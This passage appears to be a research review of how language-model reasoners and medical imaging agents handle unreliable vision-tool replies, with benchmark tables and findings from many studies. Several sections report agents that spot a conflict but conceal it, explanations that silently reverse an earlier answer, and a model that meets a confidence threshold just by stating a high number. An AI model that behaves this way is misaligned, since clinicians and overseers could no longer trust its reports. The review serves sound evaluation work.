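The selection of questions therefore explains the tool's low accuracy. On ordinary questions a tool would be right more often, so the reasoner would have fewer errors to correct and more right answers that it could change to wrong ones. The benchmark may also exaggerate how much a reasoner improves accuracy. The tool's published scores match averages over 11 answers per question. If these same 11 answers decided which questions to keep, the tool would probably score somewhat higher if it answered the questions again.

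The filter counts right answers and ignores whether the wrong ones agree, so a question passes even if the tool answered correctly once and gave the same wrong answer ten times. The questions therefore include some with varied replies and some with consistently wrong ones, and a low count can reveal only the varied replies.

The selection also raises people's scores, because it removed every question that the first person failed. A different person then answered a sample of 50 questions for each dataset and tool, so each of these scores has a margin of error of roughly 8 to 14 points. On the knowledge questions, people could look up unfamiliar terms but not the answer.

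### Scores of tools, models and people

The table compares the best of the eight reasoners, Qwen3.5-122B, with a small one, Qwen2.5-7B. Both had instructions to track their beliefs.

| Task and vision tool (accuracy, %) | Tool alone | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-122B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception, InternVL3.5-8B | 27.0 | 38.0 | 48.6 | 72.0 |
| Perception, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.3 | 42.8 | 50.8 | 70.0 |
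| Charts, InternVL3.5-8B | 35.7 | 34.8 | 59.8 | 86.0 |
| Charts, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.7 | 29.2 | 60.6 | 92.0 |
| Knowledge, InternVL3.5-8B | 25.2 | 32.9 | 61.0 | 69.3 |
| Knowledge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.3 | 35.7 | 67.7 | 74.0 |

People had access to the same replies as the models but scored 19 to 31 points higher on perception and charts, so the tools can supply more usable evidence than the models obtained. On the knowledge questions, the gap was only six to eight points. Qwen3.5-122B scored slightly higher than people on ReasonVQA, with 71.2% against 70% for one tool and 81.2% against 76% for the other, although differences this small could be chance. Some of its success there may come from what it already knew rather than from the replies.

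Most of the chart scores are worse than guessing if Nguyen and colleagues kept the format of the original FigureQA, in which every question has a yes-or-no answer. Guessing would then be right half the time, but 44 of the 48 chart scores, across all reasoners, tools and instructions, are below 50%. The selection may explain this, because a tool that is right at most five times out of 11 on a yes-or-no question is wrong more often than right, and a reasoner that relies on its direct answers will therefore do worse than guessing. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) reports a similar effect in text-based agents, which can do worse with persistently misleading tools than with no feedback at all.

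The reasoner reduced overconfidence. On perception questions, the calibration error was 49 points when the vision tool, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered alone and 22 points when the reasoner, Qwen3.5-122B, answered using that tool. Confidence here means how often repeated runs gave the same answer.

### When it helps to track beliefs

Nguyen and colleagues compared three sets of instructions. In ReAct, an established method, the reasoner writes out its reasoning, then either asks a question or answers. In Uncertainty of Thoughts, the reasoner drafts several questions, predicts how the likely replies to each would change its beliefs, and asks the most informative one. Belief-state prompting, which the researchers wrote for this benchmark, tells the reasoner to start with equal probabilities for all options, update them after each reply, cross-check replies with low counts, and answer only when it is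 at least 90% confident.

Tracking beliefs helped the strongest reasoner, Qwen3.5-122B, most on charts, where its accuracy rose from 46.2% with ReAct to 59.8% using one tool, and from 45.0% to 60.6% using the other. On perception and knowledge, the effect ranged from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 2.6, which is within the usual variation between runs. Weaker models often did better with ReAct. Llama-3.1-8B scored lower with belief tracking in five of six comparisons, including charts with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where it scored 40.8% compared with 58.2% for ReAct.

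Uncertainty of Thoughts usually scored lowest, even though GPT-5 Mini asked almost ten questions per SeedBench item when using it. This is possibly because the method rates questions by what the replies would settle, without accounting for whether the tool can answer them correctly.

### How people and models ask questions

To find out how people did better, Nguyen and colleagues sorted 1,937 queries about SeedBench and CVQA images by type. An open query asks for a general description, and a specific one asks about a particular detail. A request for confirmation, such as "Is the answer B?", invites the tool to agree.

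| Type of query (share, %) | People | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First query: open | 97 | 75 | 38 |
| First query: specific | 3 | 25 | 57 |
| Later queries: open | 26 | 8 | 2 |
| Later queries: specific | 56 | 68 | 60 |
| Later queries: confirmation | 13 | 15 | 23 |

People almost always began with an overview and often returned to one later. The models were also instructed to start with an exploratory question, but Qwen2.5-7B skipped the overview in 62% of conversations. It also asked for confirmation more often, which is risky with a tool that tends to answer "yes".

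Nguyen and colleagues also say that people challenge earlier replies, for instance by asking whether something described as red could be orange. Their counts do not support this as an explanation for the difference between people and the models. Excluding the types in the table, only 5% of people's later queries remain that could be such challenges or direct comparisons of the options, compared with 9% for the larger model and 15% for the smaller one. People and the models differ far more in their use of open questions.

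These figures suggest that a template that forbids open description could make false replies harder to detect. This is an inference, since nobody has tested people or models on this benchmark without open questions, and people may have done better for other reasons. It is plausible, though, because an open description can include facts that the reasoner would not have asked about, such as the linked arms, and these can later contradict a false reply. The rules that Ye and colleagues wrote for VISTA still allow a query about what is in the image, and in the example with the two sculptures that query produced the first evidence against the false count of people. A template that allows only questions about whether a named finding is present would exclude that query.

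Open description is risky in medicine, since most full descriptions in *HalluCXR* contained a hallucination. As a compromise, a designer could try having the tool give one open description, which the reasoner uses only to look for contradictions with later, narrower replies.

### Deciding too early

Nguyen and colleagues also examined how the models' beliefs changed during a conversation. They replayed each conversation up to a given reply and asked the same model how likely it had considered each option at that point. These reports may not match what determined the answer, but they differed clearly between the two models.

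Qwen2.5-7B's average confidence in its final answer was 0.93 when it was wrong and 0.89 when it was right. The probability it gave to the correct option rose only slightly, from 0.25 at the start to about 0.32 at the end. For Qwen3.5-122B, that probability rose to 0.44 on SeedBench and 0.57 on CVQA.

The smaller model also became confident sooner. After a single reply, it was more than 70% confident in one option in 46% of SeedBench conversations, compared with 13% for the larger model. The prompt required it to be at least 90% confident before answering, and it seems to have met this condition by stating a high number instead of gathering more evidence. A designer therefore can't rely on a confidence threshold in the prompt to stop a weak reasoner from answering too early.

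### What the count is worth

To test whether the counts themselves help, Nguyen and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B the true counts, no counts or random ones. True counts improved accuracy on most of the perception and chart questions, so the models make some use of them. On CVQA, which asks about local culture, true counts sometimes lowered accuracy, because the tool can be consistently wrong where it lacks the relevant information. People's accuracy fell sharply with random counts on SeedBench and CVQA, evidently because they relied on the counts more than the models did.

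Raising the number of samples from 5 to 11 changed accuracy by at most 3.6 points in either direction. More samples give a better estimate of how consistent the tool's replies are, but they don't show whether a consistent reply is true.

One CVQA question is about the name of a building in Mongolia. The tool first described a theatre with classical architecture (a count of three). When the reasoner asked which of the four answer options it was, the tool chose the Ulaanbaatar Department Store (a count of four). It later replied that no visible sign identified the building as that store (also a count of four).

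Nguyen and colleagues treat this as the tool giving a fact and then contradicting it with equal consistency, so the counts could not show which reply was correct. Strictly, both replies could be true, since a building can be recognisable without a sign. The reasoner then queried the tool about distinctive features, and the tool described a modern design, again with a count of four, although the photograph shows a neoclassical building. The reasoner used this false description as support for the department store, so it reached the right answer partly because of an error.

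In another example, the question is whether a woman's boots overlap her jeans, her jeans overlap her boots, or the two are side by side. A person asked about the overlap twice and got opposite replies, "jeans over boots" with a count of four and "boots over jeans" with a count of five. The person then asked what was near each item and correctly concluded from the replies that the two were side by side. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-122B also received contradictory replies and detected the conflict, but both answered incorrectly. The smaller model chose the reply with the highest count, and the larger one followed the later replies with higher counts.

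### A stronger tool and a trained reasoner

In a small pilot, Nguyen and colleagues paired Qwen3.5-122B with a stronger tool, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. They used the questions they had selected for InternVL3.5-8B, 100 from each dataset.

| Dataset (accuracy, %) | Gemini alone | Gemini with the reasoner | InternVL3.5-8B with the reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVQA | 85.2 | 81.0 | 61.2 |
| ReasonVQA | 76.1 | 74.6 | 71.2 |
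| MMStar | 62.1 | 67.0 | 50.6 |
| SeedBench | 49.1 | 50.4 | 48.6 |
| FigureQA | 37.8 | 68.6 | 59.8 |

Apart from the charts in FigureQA, the gains and losses cancel out, and Gemini averages 68.1% alone and 68.3% with the reasoner. On CVQA, Gemini was already right 85% of the time, so the reasoner had few errors to correct and many right answers to overturn. The gain on charts was large partly because this version of Gemini is unusually weak at reading them. Another version, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 61.6% on the charts without the reasoner and 67.0% with it. Before adding a reasoner to a tool that already works well, a designer should therefore compare the full system with the tool alone.

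Training on successful conversations did not reliably teach a reasoner to handle bad replies. Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,800 of its own conversations about SeedBench images that had ended in the right answer. Accuracy rose in five of the ten combinations of dataset and tool and fell in the other five. The largest gain was 7.4 points, on SeedBench, and the largest loss was 11.4 points, on ReasonVQA. A conversation can end in the right answer after a lucky guess, so training on successful conversations may also teach the model bad habits.

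VISTA's reasoner also did not benefit from copying successes and improved only with reinforcement learning, so that method might work better on VisualNoiseQA too. Nguyen and colleagues did not test it.

### Consistent wrong answers from medical tools

Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, used agreement to decide which answers a medical tool should withhold. They put 706 questions about medical images to two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, 15 times each, and grouped answers with the same meaning. If group $i$ contains a share $p_i$ of the answers, the disagreement score is

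$$-\sum_i p_i \log_{10} p_i$$

The score is 0 when all 15 answers agree and about 1.18 when they all differ. Keeping only questions with a score of at most 0.3 raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 51.7% to 76.3%, but left 334 of the 706 questions.

Most of this gain came from dropping the hardest kinds of question. Of the 334 questions that remained, 294 asked about the type of scan, the viewing plane or the organ, which GPT-4o usually got right. If its accuracy on each kind of question had stayed the same, the change in the mix would still have raised its overall score to about 69%.

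Agreement was much less useful for finding disease. GPT-4.1 gave sufficiently consistent answers to 31 of 125 questions about abnormalities, and only three of these (9.7%) were right, compared with 12.8% before filtering. On a separate set of 206 cases that required a diagnosis, filtering raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 34.5% to 45.2%, so more than half of its consistent diagnoses were still wrong. In the 2025 preprint of the study, Wienholt and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures consistency and not correctness, so an error that the model repeats will pass the filter.

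A yes-or-no format makes this filter even weaker. With only two possible answers, the disagreement score can't exceed 0.301, so a threshold of 0.3 would reject a set of 15 answers only if they split eight to seven. A designer who switches to yes-or-no replies would need a new threshold.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested such questions with seven VLMs and three medical datasets in *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation*. They measured how well different scores separate wrong answers from right ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. AUROC is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. A score based on agreement between sampled answers reached an AUROC of only about 0.56. If a clinic accepted at most 5% wrong answers, the models could use this score to answer about 4% of the questions.

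Their alternative tests whether an answer depends on the image. It compares the probabilities that a model gives to "yes" and "no" for the real image with those for no image, a black image, a noisy one and a blurred one. A small statistical model, trained on questions with known answers, converts the changes into a risk score. The score reached an AUROC of 0.74 and would let the models answer about 32% of the questions at the same error limit. The useful signal was how far the balance between "yes" and "no" shifted, as checking only whether the answer stayed the same reached 0.54, barely better than chance. As with the image comparisons in Ask4VG, the designer would have to build this test into the vision tool.

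The tool's probabilities can also help identify unreliable replies without altered images. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, calculated uncertainty from the probabilities behind a single yes-or-no answer about a chest X-ray. When they set aside the most uncertain 20% of questions, 3.3% of the remaining answers were wrong, and 5.7% changed when they reworded the question. For LLaVA-Rad, the uncertainty score had an AUROC of 0.83.

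Counting the answers in five sampled replies gives only a rough estimate of the probability the tool assigns to each answer. A tool that gives "yes" a probability of 80% will still produce five identical "yes" replies about a third of the time. If designers can read the tool's probabilities, they could pass these to the reasoner instead of a count. But a high probability does not prove that the tool used the image. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the models gave their answers an average probability of 79% even with no image.

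*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that, as text-only language models grow, errors that vary between samples become much rarer, while errors that a model repeats every time stay as common or increase. If the same holds for vision tools, checking whether repeated replies agree will catch a smaller share of the errors in stronger tools. Repeated errors often differ between models, so comparing the replies with a second model's may catch some of them.

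### Noticing a false result and using it anyway

A language model may recognise a bad reply and still use it. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 language models tools for web search, document summaries and calculation, and replaced the relevant part of the tools' output with plausible false content. The models repeated the false content in 68% of final answers with search, 40% with summaries and 36% with calculation. Even on search questions they could answer correctly without a tool, they adopted the false result 56% of the time.

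Many of the models detected that something was wrong. When two Qwen models adopted a false calculation, their written reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases and contained the correct value in 73% and 64%. Across all models, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted a false search result or calculation included a warning to the user.

Explicit warnings about reliability had little effect. Six models adopted false search results 75.4% of the time when the results had no label, 74.9% when they were labeled as highly reliable and 70.3% when they were labeled as having low reliability. Telling the models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls lowered the rate to 70.0%. Additional training also helped little, and some methods made the models adopt false results more often.

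The source of a false result mattered much more for calculations. Six models adopted false numbers 40.2% of the time when the numbers came from their own tool calls, but only 1.8% of the time when the user supplied them. The two conditions also differed in whether the models could use tools, so the source alone may not explain the gap. Still, a designer could test whether a reasoner becomes more critical when the vision tool's replies are presented as a report from someone else. A text-only reasoner would probably find false replies about an image harder to reject than false calculations, because it can redo a calculation but cannot look at the image.

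## What medical agents do when a tool reports a false finding

Most of the medical agents described here can check a false finding against the image, so their results do not transfer directly to a text-only reasoner. Only two, RadAgent and EndoCogniAgent, let a language model without the image decide which tool to use next. A text-only reasoner would probably accept false findings more often, but none of these studies tested that. All the studies use clinical tasks, and several restrict answers to yes or no.

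### A correct answer followed by a false finding

A commission error means giving up a correct judgement because an automated aid reports something false. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) measured how often agents do this in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*. In August 2026 they asked four of Anthropic's Claude models 20 yes-or-no questions from VQA-RAD. Each model answered first from the image alone, then again after receiving a finding that contradicted the correct answer, with its first answer still in the conversation.

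In one version, the model could call an image-analysis tool, which returned the false finding as structured data. In the other, the same finding appeared in the conversation as a quotation from a radiologist. The tool was a program that reversed the correct answer, and nobody warned the models that a finding might be false. The table covers only the questions that each model had answered correctly at first.

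| Model | Correct first answers | Gave up the answer, tool (%) | Gave up the answer, radiologist (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 42.9 | 85.7 |
| Sonnet 5 | 15 | 20.0 | 86.7 |
| Opus 5 | 13 | 7.7 | 76.9 |

Opus 5 changed 1 of its 13 correct answers after the tool's report and 10 after the radiologist's. Whenever a model changed an answer after the tool's report, it also changed that answer after the radiologist's.

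The results with the tool make Sonnet 5 look more resistant to false findings than it was, because it didn't call the tool for seven of its 15 questions and so never received the false finding. When it did call the tool, it gave up three of its eight answers, or 37.5%.

Opus 5 resisted false findings partly by ignoring the tool. On 16 of 18 questions, it gave the same answer whether the tool reported the truth or the opposite. It had the lowest accuracy without a tool, at 72.2%, compared with 90.0% for Haiku 4.5. These figures imply that Opus 5 answered at most 14 of the 18 questions correctly even when the tool was right. Ignoring a tool protects an agent from false findings but also prevents the tool from correcting the agent's mistakes. A text-only reasoner cannot ignore the tool, because it has no other evidence about the image.

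### Does the source matter, or the delivery?

The two versions of the experiment differed in more than the source of the finding, so the result doesn't show that models trust radiologists more than software. The model had to request the tool's finding, which arrived as data labeled with the tool's name. The radiologist's finding arrived unrequested, as ordinary prose in the user's message. Models may discount tool output no matter who produced it, or they may defer to anything the user tells them.

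Roy and colleagues propose two further versions that would separate these explanations, but have not run them. One would put a tool's finding in the user's message, and the other would let the model retrieve a radiologist's finding through a tool. The researchers had expected the source to make no difference, because in an earlier experiment wrong advice reduced clinicians' accuracy equally whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert.

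*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* reported the opposite pattern for arithmetic, where models adopted false numbers far more often from their own tool calls than from the user. The tasks are too different for us to explain the contrast. Still, it is a reason for designers to be careful about presenting a vision tool's replies as someone else's report in the hope of making the reasoner more critical, because the reasoner may become less critical if the report seems to come from a radiologist.

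The audit is also small. Roy and colleagues had planned to use 251 questions, and they estimate that each percentage could be off by about 20 points. For Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, the difference between the two versions is still unlikely to be due to chance, even after correcting for testing four models. With two other ways of introducing the radiologist's claim, every model still gave up at least 53.8% of its correct answers.

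### Explanations that leave out the conflict

The models almost never mentioned that the new finding contradicted their first answer. Roy and colleagues sorted the commission errors into eleven groups by model and condition. In ten groups, no explanation mentioned a conflict, and in the eleventh, two of 13 did. Sonnet 5, one of the four models in the audit, labelled the explanations, and no person checked its labels, so this result needs confirmation.

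In one case, Opus 5 first wrote that both halves of the diaphragm had their normal dome shape, with no sign of over-inflated lungs. After the radiologist's claim, it reported over-inflated lungs and a diaphragm that had lost its dome shape. It said these findings agreed with the radiologist but did not mention its earlier description. A doctor who read only the second explanation would see a confident reading of the image and an expert who agreed with it.

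A program could detect such changes by saving the agent's first answer and comparing it with the tool's finding. This comparison would have flagged every false finding in the table, because the first answers were all correct. After Haiku 4.5 had the chance to consult the tool, its final answer contradicted the false finding in only three of 18 cases. The comparison requires an agent that can see the image, since a text-only reasoner has nothing to base a first answer on.

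Roy and colleagues also told the models to verify automated findings against the image. Haiku 4.5 then abandoned 50.0% of its correct answers instead of 83.3%, Sonnet 4.6 abandoned 21.4% instead of 42.9%, and Sonnet 5 abandoned none instead of 20.0%. Opus 5's rate did not change. These results are encouraging, but with so few questions, none of the differences was statistically significant after correction. The instruction also did not make the models disclose the conflict, and they can follow it only if they have access to the image.

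### Radiologists make similar mistakes

Roy and colleagues compare their audit with an experiment on people. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion and gave them a suggested rating for each. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms but wrong for 12 of the other 40.

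| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, suggestion right (%) | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

The differences between the columns are not rates of commission errors. The radiologists gave no rating before they saw the suggestion, so some might have been wrong anyway, and the correct suggestions probably raised the scores in the first column. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also points out that the AI system was simulated.

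A newer experiment is closer to the audit because the same people read the same images with and without help. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On cancers that the tool missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when they used the tool, even though it had only left these cancers unmarked and made no false statement about them.

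On healthy cases that the tool wrongly marked as suspicious, however, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The researchers concluded that readers may dismiss false alarms, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The readers' experience, a median of 14 years, may have helped. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms reduced the share of brain scans rated as unremarkable from 63.3% to 23.3% among inexperienced readers, but the share stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers.

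A doctor who reviews an agent's answers is a useful but imperfect safeguard, even when the doctor can see the image. The doctor's judgement is more independent if they form it before seeing the agent's answer.

### Why agreement means little when answers are yes or no

Agreement between two components of an agent does not prove that their answer is correct. When a question has only two possible answers, such as whether a skin lesion is cancerous, two wrong components always agree. If the lesion is cancerous, for example, both must have answered "no". Disagreement can therefore reveal an error only when one component is right.

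Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled or Independent?*, turned this into a limit on how many faulty cases a comparison can reveal. Let $p_2$ be the share of cases in which only the tool is wrong, $p_3$ the share in which only the reasoner is wrong, and $p_{4a}$ the share in which both are wrong and give the same answer. At least one component is wrong in $p_2+p_3+p_{4a}$ of all cases, and the two disagree in $p_2+p_3$. The share of faulty cases that disagreement can reveal is therefore

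$$R = \frac{p_2+p_3}{p_2+p_3+p_{4a}}$$

If each component is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the other, then $p_2 = p_3 = 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$ and $p_{4a} = 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$. This gives $R = 0.32/0.36 \approx 0.89$, so disagreement reveals most of the faulty cases.

Paul and colleagues measured $R$ for an agent that classifies photographs of skin lesions as cancer or not cancer. A tool searches a reference collection for similar photographs and takes the most common diagnosis among them. A VLM receives the photograph and the tool's results and gives the agent's answer. The researchers introduced a fault into each of 344 test photographs, so the tool and the VLM worked from the same faulty image. They compared two processing orders. In one, the tool cut out the lesion before searching, and in the other it searched with the whole photograph.

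| Share of all cases (%) | Cut out the lesion first | Search with the whole photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one component wrong | 22 | 46 |
| Both components wrong | 55 | 35 |

The first row follows from the published figures. For the two orders,

$$R = \frac{0.22}{0.22+0.55} \approx 0.29 \qquad\text{and}\qquad R = \frac{0.46}{0.46+0.35} \approx 0.57$$

When the tool searched with the whole photograph, it first had to shrink the image, which largely removed the fault. The tool was then more often right and contradicted the VLM. Cutting out the lesion first preserved the fault, so the fault misled both the tool and the VLM. Testing only on the original photographs would not have revealed this difference, because the two approaches had almost the same balanced accuracy on them (77.2% and 76.6%).

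$R$ is so low partly because the components were wrong so often. With the whole photograph, the VLM was wrong in about 73% of cases and the tool in about 43%. If their mistakes were independent, both would have been wrong in 31% of cases, close to the 35% that Paul and colleagues observed. When the lesion was cut out first, both were wrong in 55% of cases. Independent mistakes could explain at most about 44%, so the components did tend to fail together in that order.

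The VLM and the search tool failed together partly because the VLM used the tool's results. Removing those results from the VLM's input reduced the share of cases where both were wrong from 55% to 38%. Some of the remaining overlap could be due to both using the same image. Repeated replies from one tool may also share errors, as may the outputs of different models, as in *HalluCXR*.

Paul and colleagues also built a safeguard that queried the VLM again, without the search results, if the components' outputs conflicted or the image had unusual statistics. The system gave no answer if the VLM's new replies were inconsistent. When the system used the whole photograph, this reduced the share of answers that were consistently wrong from 38% to 16%, and the system still answered 82% of cases. When the lesion was cut out first, the share fell only from 44% to 40%. These figures apply to one kind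 of fault, and blurred or heavily compressed images did not detectably make the agent more error-prone than a VLM working alone.

Agreement between a text-only reasoner and its tool is even weaker evidence, because the reasoner can't see the image to check the tool's finding. It would have to compare two tools, and $R$ would then depend on how often both are wrong.

### What finer answer categories could add

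More specific answers could make some shared errors visible. If the components had to name one of six skin conditions instead of answering "cancer" or "not cancer", both could be wrong and still disagree. Let $p_{4b}$ be the share of such cases. Then

$$R = \frac{p_2+p_3+p_{4b}}{p_2+p_3+p_{4a}+p_{4b}}$$

Suppose the lesion is cut out first and half of the cases with two wrong answers now involve two different diagnoses. If nothing else changed, $R$ would rise from 0.29 to about 0.64. But the fault could instead lead both components to the same wrong diagnosis, and then finer categories would add nothing. Paul and colleagues had data on six diagnoses but did not test them.

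Finer categories can reveal a disagreement, but they do not show which component is wrong. They also create disagreements that may not affect the decision, such as when both components recognise a cancer but name different types. Paul and colleagues suggest adding evidence that does not come from the image, such as a doctor's earlier assessment. A text-only reasoner could also use such evidence, but they did not test this either.

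### When several medical agents agree

Some medical systems have several language-model agents discuss a case as if they were specialists in different fields. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested six such systems on 14,400 cases, including written questions and questions about images. The systems did not consistently outperform a single model.

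In 98% of cases, at least one agent repeated its initial view during the discussion instead of re-examining the evidence. In 29% of cases, the system gave weight to an agent's supposed speciality without checking whether the evidence supported that agent's claim. On VQA-RAD, this happened in 48% of cases. In 5% of all cases, a wrong consensus suppressed a correct minority view.

Following either the majority or the supposed specialist could lead to a wrong answer. In one VQA-RAD case, a radiology agent correctly identified enlarged ventricles (fluid-filled spaces in the brain), but the system followed two agents that considered them normal. In a case with a pelvic scan, two agents supported one answer, but the system chose another because the agent labelled "Radiology" preferred it.

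Undue weight on an agent's role became more common as discussions went on, affecting 35% of summaries in the first round and 69% in the third. Discussion may not have caused the increase, because the cases that reached a third round were probably harder. The rates are approximate, since a language model did the auditing. When medical experts checked a sample, they rejected 48 of the 200 failures it had flagged and found six that it had missed among 200 other cases.

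Zhu and colleagues advise clinicians to check the agents' stated findings against the original image before considering the conclusion, and to treat repetition of a view as weak support for it. They also recommend that systems display minority views and unresolved contradictions. A text-only reasoner could report contradictions between its tools, but someone who can see the image would have to resolve them.

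### Learning which tool to trust

An agent could learn from experience which tool is more reliable for which question. *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?* (Huai, Yang and Li, 2026) describes TEA-CXA, an agent trained to do this for chest X-rays. It consults two medical VLMs, MedGemma-4B and Lingshu-7B. When they disagree during training, the agent tries accepting one or the other and receives a reward if its final answer is correct.

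On 618 multiple-choice questions, TEA-CXA scored 73.8%, compared with 70.2% for Lingshu, the better of the two tools. When the tools disagreed and one was right, TEA-CXA chose the right one 63.8% of the time. MedRAX's method, using the same models without this training, did so 57.5% of the time. The published percentages imply 174 such disagreements, so training produced about 11 more correct choices. They also imply that always trusting Lingshu would have been right in about 56% of these disagreements.

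The gain was uneven across the three groups of questions. On the largest group, TEA-CXA chose the right tool 56.3% of the time and MedRAX's method 55.5%, a difference of one question. Huai and colleagues trained and tested the agent on different questions from the same benchmark, so it is unclear whether the learned preferences would hold at another hospital.

Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Mind the Tool Failures*. Their agent, CSRL, chooses among six chest X-ray tools for each case. Training rewards accurate probabilities, with a small bonus when the agent correctly overrules a majority of the tools and an equal penalty when it is wrong to do so. Training also uses more of the cases in which the tools disagree.

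| Method | Average accuracy, six datasets (%) | Accuracy, RSNA pneumonia dataset (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single tool on average | 74.7 | 68.3 |
| Best tool for each disease | 73.4 | 49.2 |
| Majority vote | 77.6 | 74.5 |
| CSRL | 82.2 | 77.2 |

Choosing the best tool for each disease was about 80% accurate on the two datasets that supplied CSRL's training images but failed on the RSNA dataset. A tool that is reliable for one set of patients may therefore be unreliable for another. CSRL was more robust, but its average F1 score was 0.58, so it still often missed findings and raised false alarms.

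Both agents receive the X-ray, but not everything they learn requires it. A text-only reasoner could learn that one tool is better at questions about the heart, because the question mentions the heart. It could also use a majority vote, which accounted for 2.9 of CSRL's 7.5-point advantage over the best single tool. But it could not recognise from the image that an X-ray is of a kind the tool often misreads. No method of choosing between tools helps when they all make the same mistake.

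### Checking findings against the image

A system can also withhold the image from its reasoner and have a separate component do the checking. *EndoCogniAgent* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for endoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to examine the digestive tract. GPT-4.1 plans each step from the question and a written record of earlier findings. Specialist tools then classify, locate or outline lesions.

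After each tool result, GPT-4o looks at the image and scores how well it supports the finding and whether the finding fits the earlier ones. If the finding is unsupported or conflicts with earlier ones, the system marks it as pending and suggests what to check next. A new finding can still replace an earlier one it contradicts if later evidence supports the new one.

| Version | Visual questions correct (%) | Lesions located correctly (%) | Written answers accepted (%) |
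|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 62.75 | 38.29 | 63.10 |
| Tools without checks | 76.41 | 82.11 | 49.25 |
| Tools with checks | 77.91 | 76.72 | 65.31 |
| Tools with checks and memory | 85.23 | 88.17 | 71.13 |

The checks improved written answers considerably but visual answers only slightly, and they made the system worse at locating lesions. This may be because GPT-4o rejected correct results from a better tool. On its own, GPT-4o located only 38% of lesions correctly. Adding a memory of earlier findings made the system better at locating lesions than it had been without the checks.

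Another language model judged whether the written answers were acceptable. Three endoscopists also rated 100 examples without knowing which system wrote them. They accepted 71% of the full system's answers and 50% of GPT-4o's. They did not rate the version without checks, so their ratings do not isolate the effect of checking.

A text-only reasoner could use this remedy, because only the checker needs the image. But the checker is another fallible VLM, and a fault in the image could mislead both it and the tool. Tang and colleagues measured overall performance and did not insert false findings to see how many the checker would catch.

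### Resisting a false hint without seeing the scan

In *RadAgent*, Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues (2026) tested a system whose main language model cannot see the image. The model, Qwen3-14B, writes reports on chest CT scans using ten tools. It starts with a draft from CT-Chat, a vision-language model for CT scans, and then works through a checklist of nine areas, such as the lungs. The checklist sets the topics, but the model chooses which tools to use and how to word its questions.

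For 1,000 scans, the researchers added a hint to the user's request to test whether the systems could resist misleading information. A false hint might say that the user thinks the scan shows calcium in the artery walls when it does not. Of the findings each system had originally reported correctly, RadAgent still reported 83.7% correctly after a false hint, and CT-Chat alone 58.9%. The researchers attribute the difference to the tools' replies, which gave RadAgent evidence against the hint.

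When a true or false hint changed RadAgent's conclusion, its report or the record of its steps mentioned the hint's influence in 37.0% of cases, while CT-Chat's output never did. Roschewitz and colleagues consider 37.0% an upper estimate because a language model judged whether the influence was mentioned.

This remedy can work without giving the language model the image, but the tools must have access to it and their replies must be reliable. In this test, the false information came from the user, and the tools' replies could contradict it. Roschewitz and colleagues did not falsify those replies, so their result does not show whether RadAgent would resist a false finding from the tools it uses to check everything else.

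## Correct answers that do not depend on the image

A reasoner can give the right answer even when the vision tool's replies are useless, because the question, the answer options, the patient's history or knowledge of common diseases may be enough. Accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that the tool works. Researchers test for this by removing or altering the image and checking whether the answer changes. Nearly all the tests below use clinical questions, and most restrict the form of the answer. None involves a text-only reasoner that asks a vision tool questions.

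### Clues outside the image

A model can guess some answers from the wording of the question. If someone asks what the scissors are doing during an operation, "cutting" is a good guess. In *SurgCheck* (2026), a model's accuracy on questions about surgical actions fell only from 79.4% to 72.6% when the images were removed. Small changes to the wording, such as replacing an instrument's name with "tool", lowered accuracy substantially even though the model still had the images.

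Answer options also contain clues. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with 175 questions from a medical journal's case challenges, all of which clinicians had agreed required the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them, compared with 20% for random guessing. The researchers then replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. Without the images, accuracy fell to 20.0%, so the model's earlier advantage over guessing had come from the original options. With the images, accuracy rose to 90.9%, because the wrong options were now easy to rule out.

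Replacing one wrong option with "Unknown" raised accuracy by five to eight points. The models seem to have ruled out "Unknown" as they would any other wrong option, so adding a "cannot tell" option to a template may not get them to abstain.

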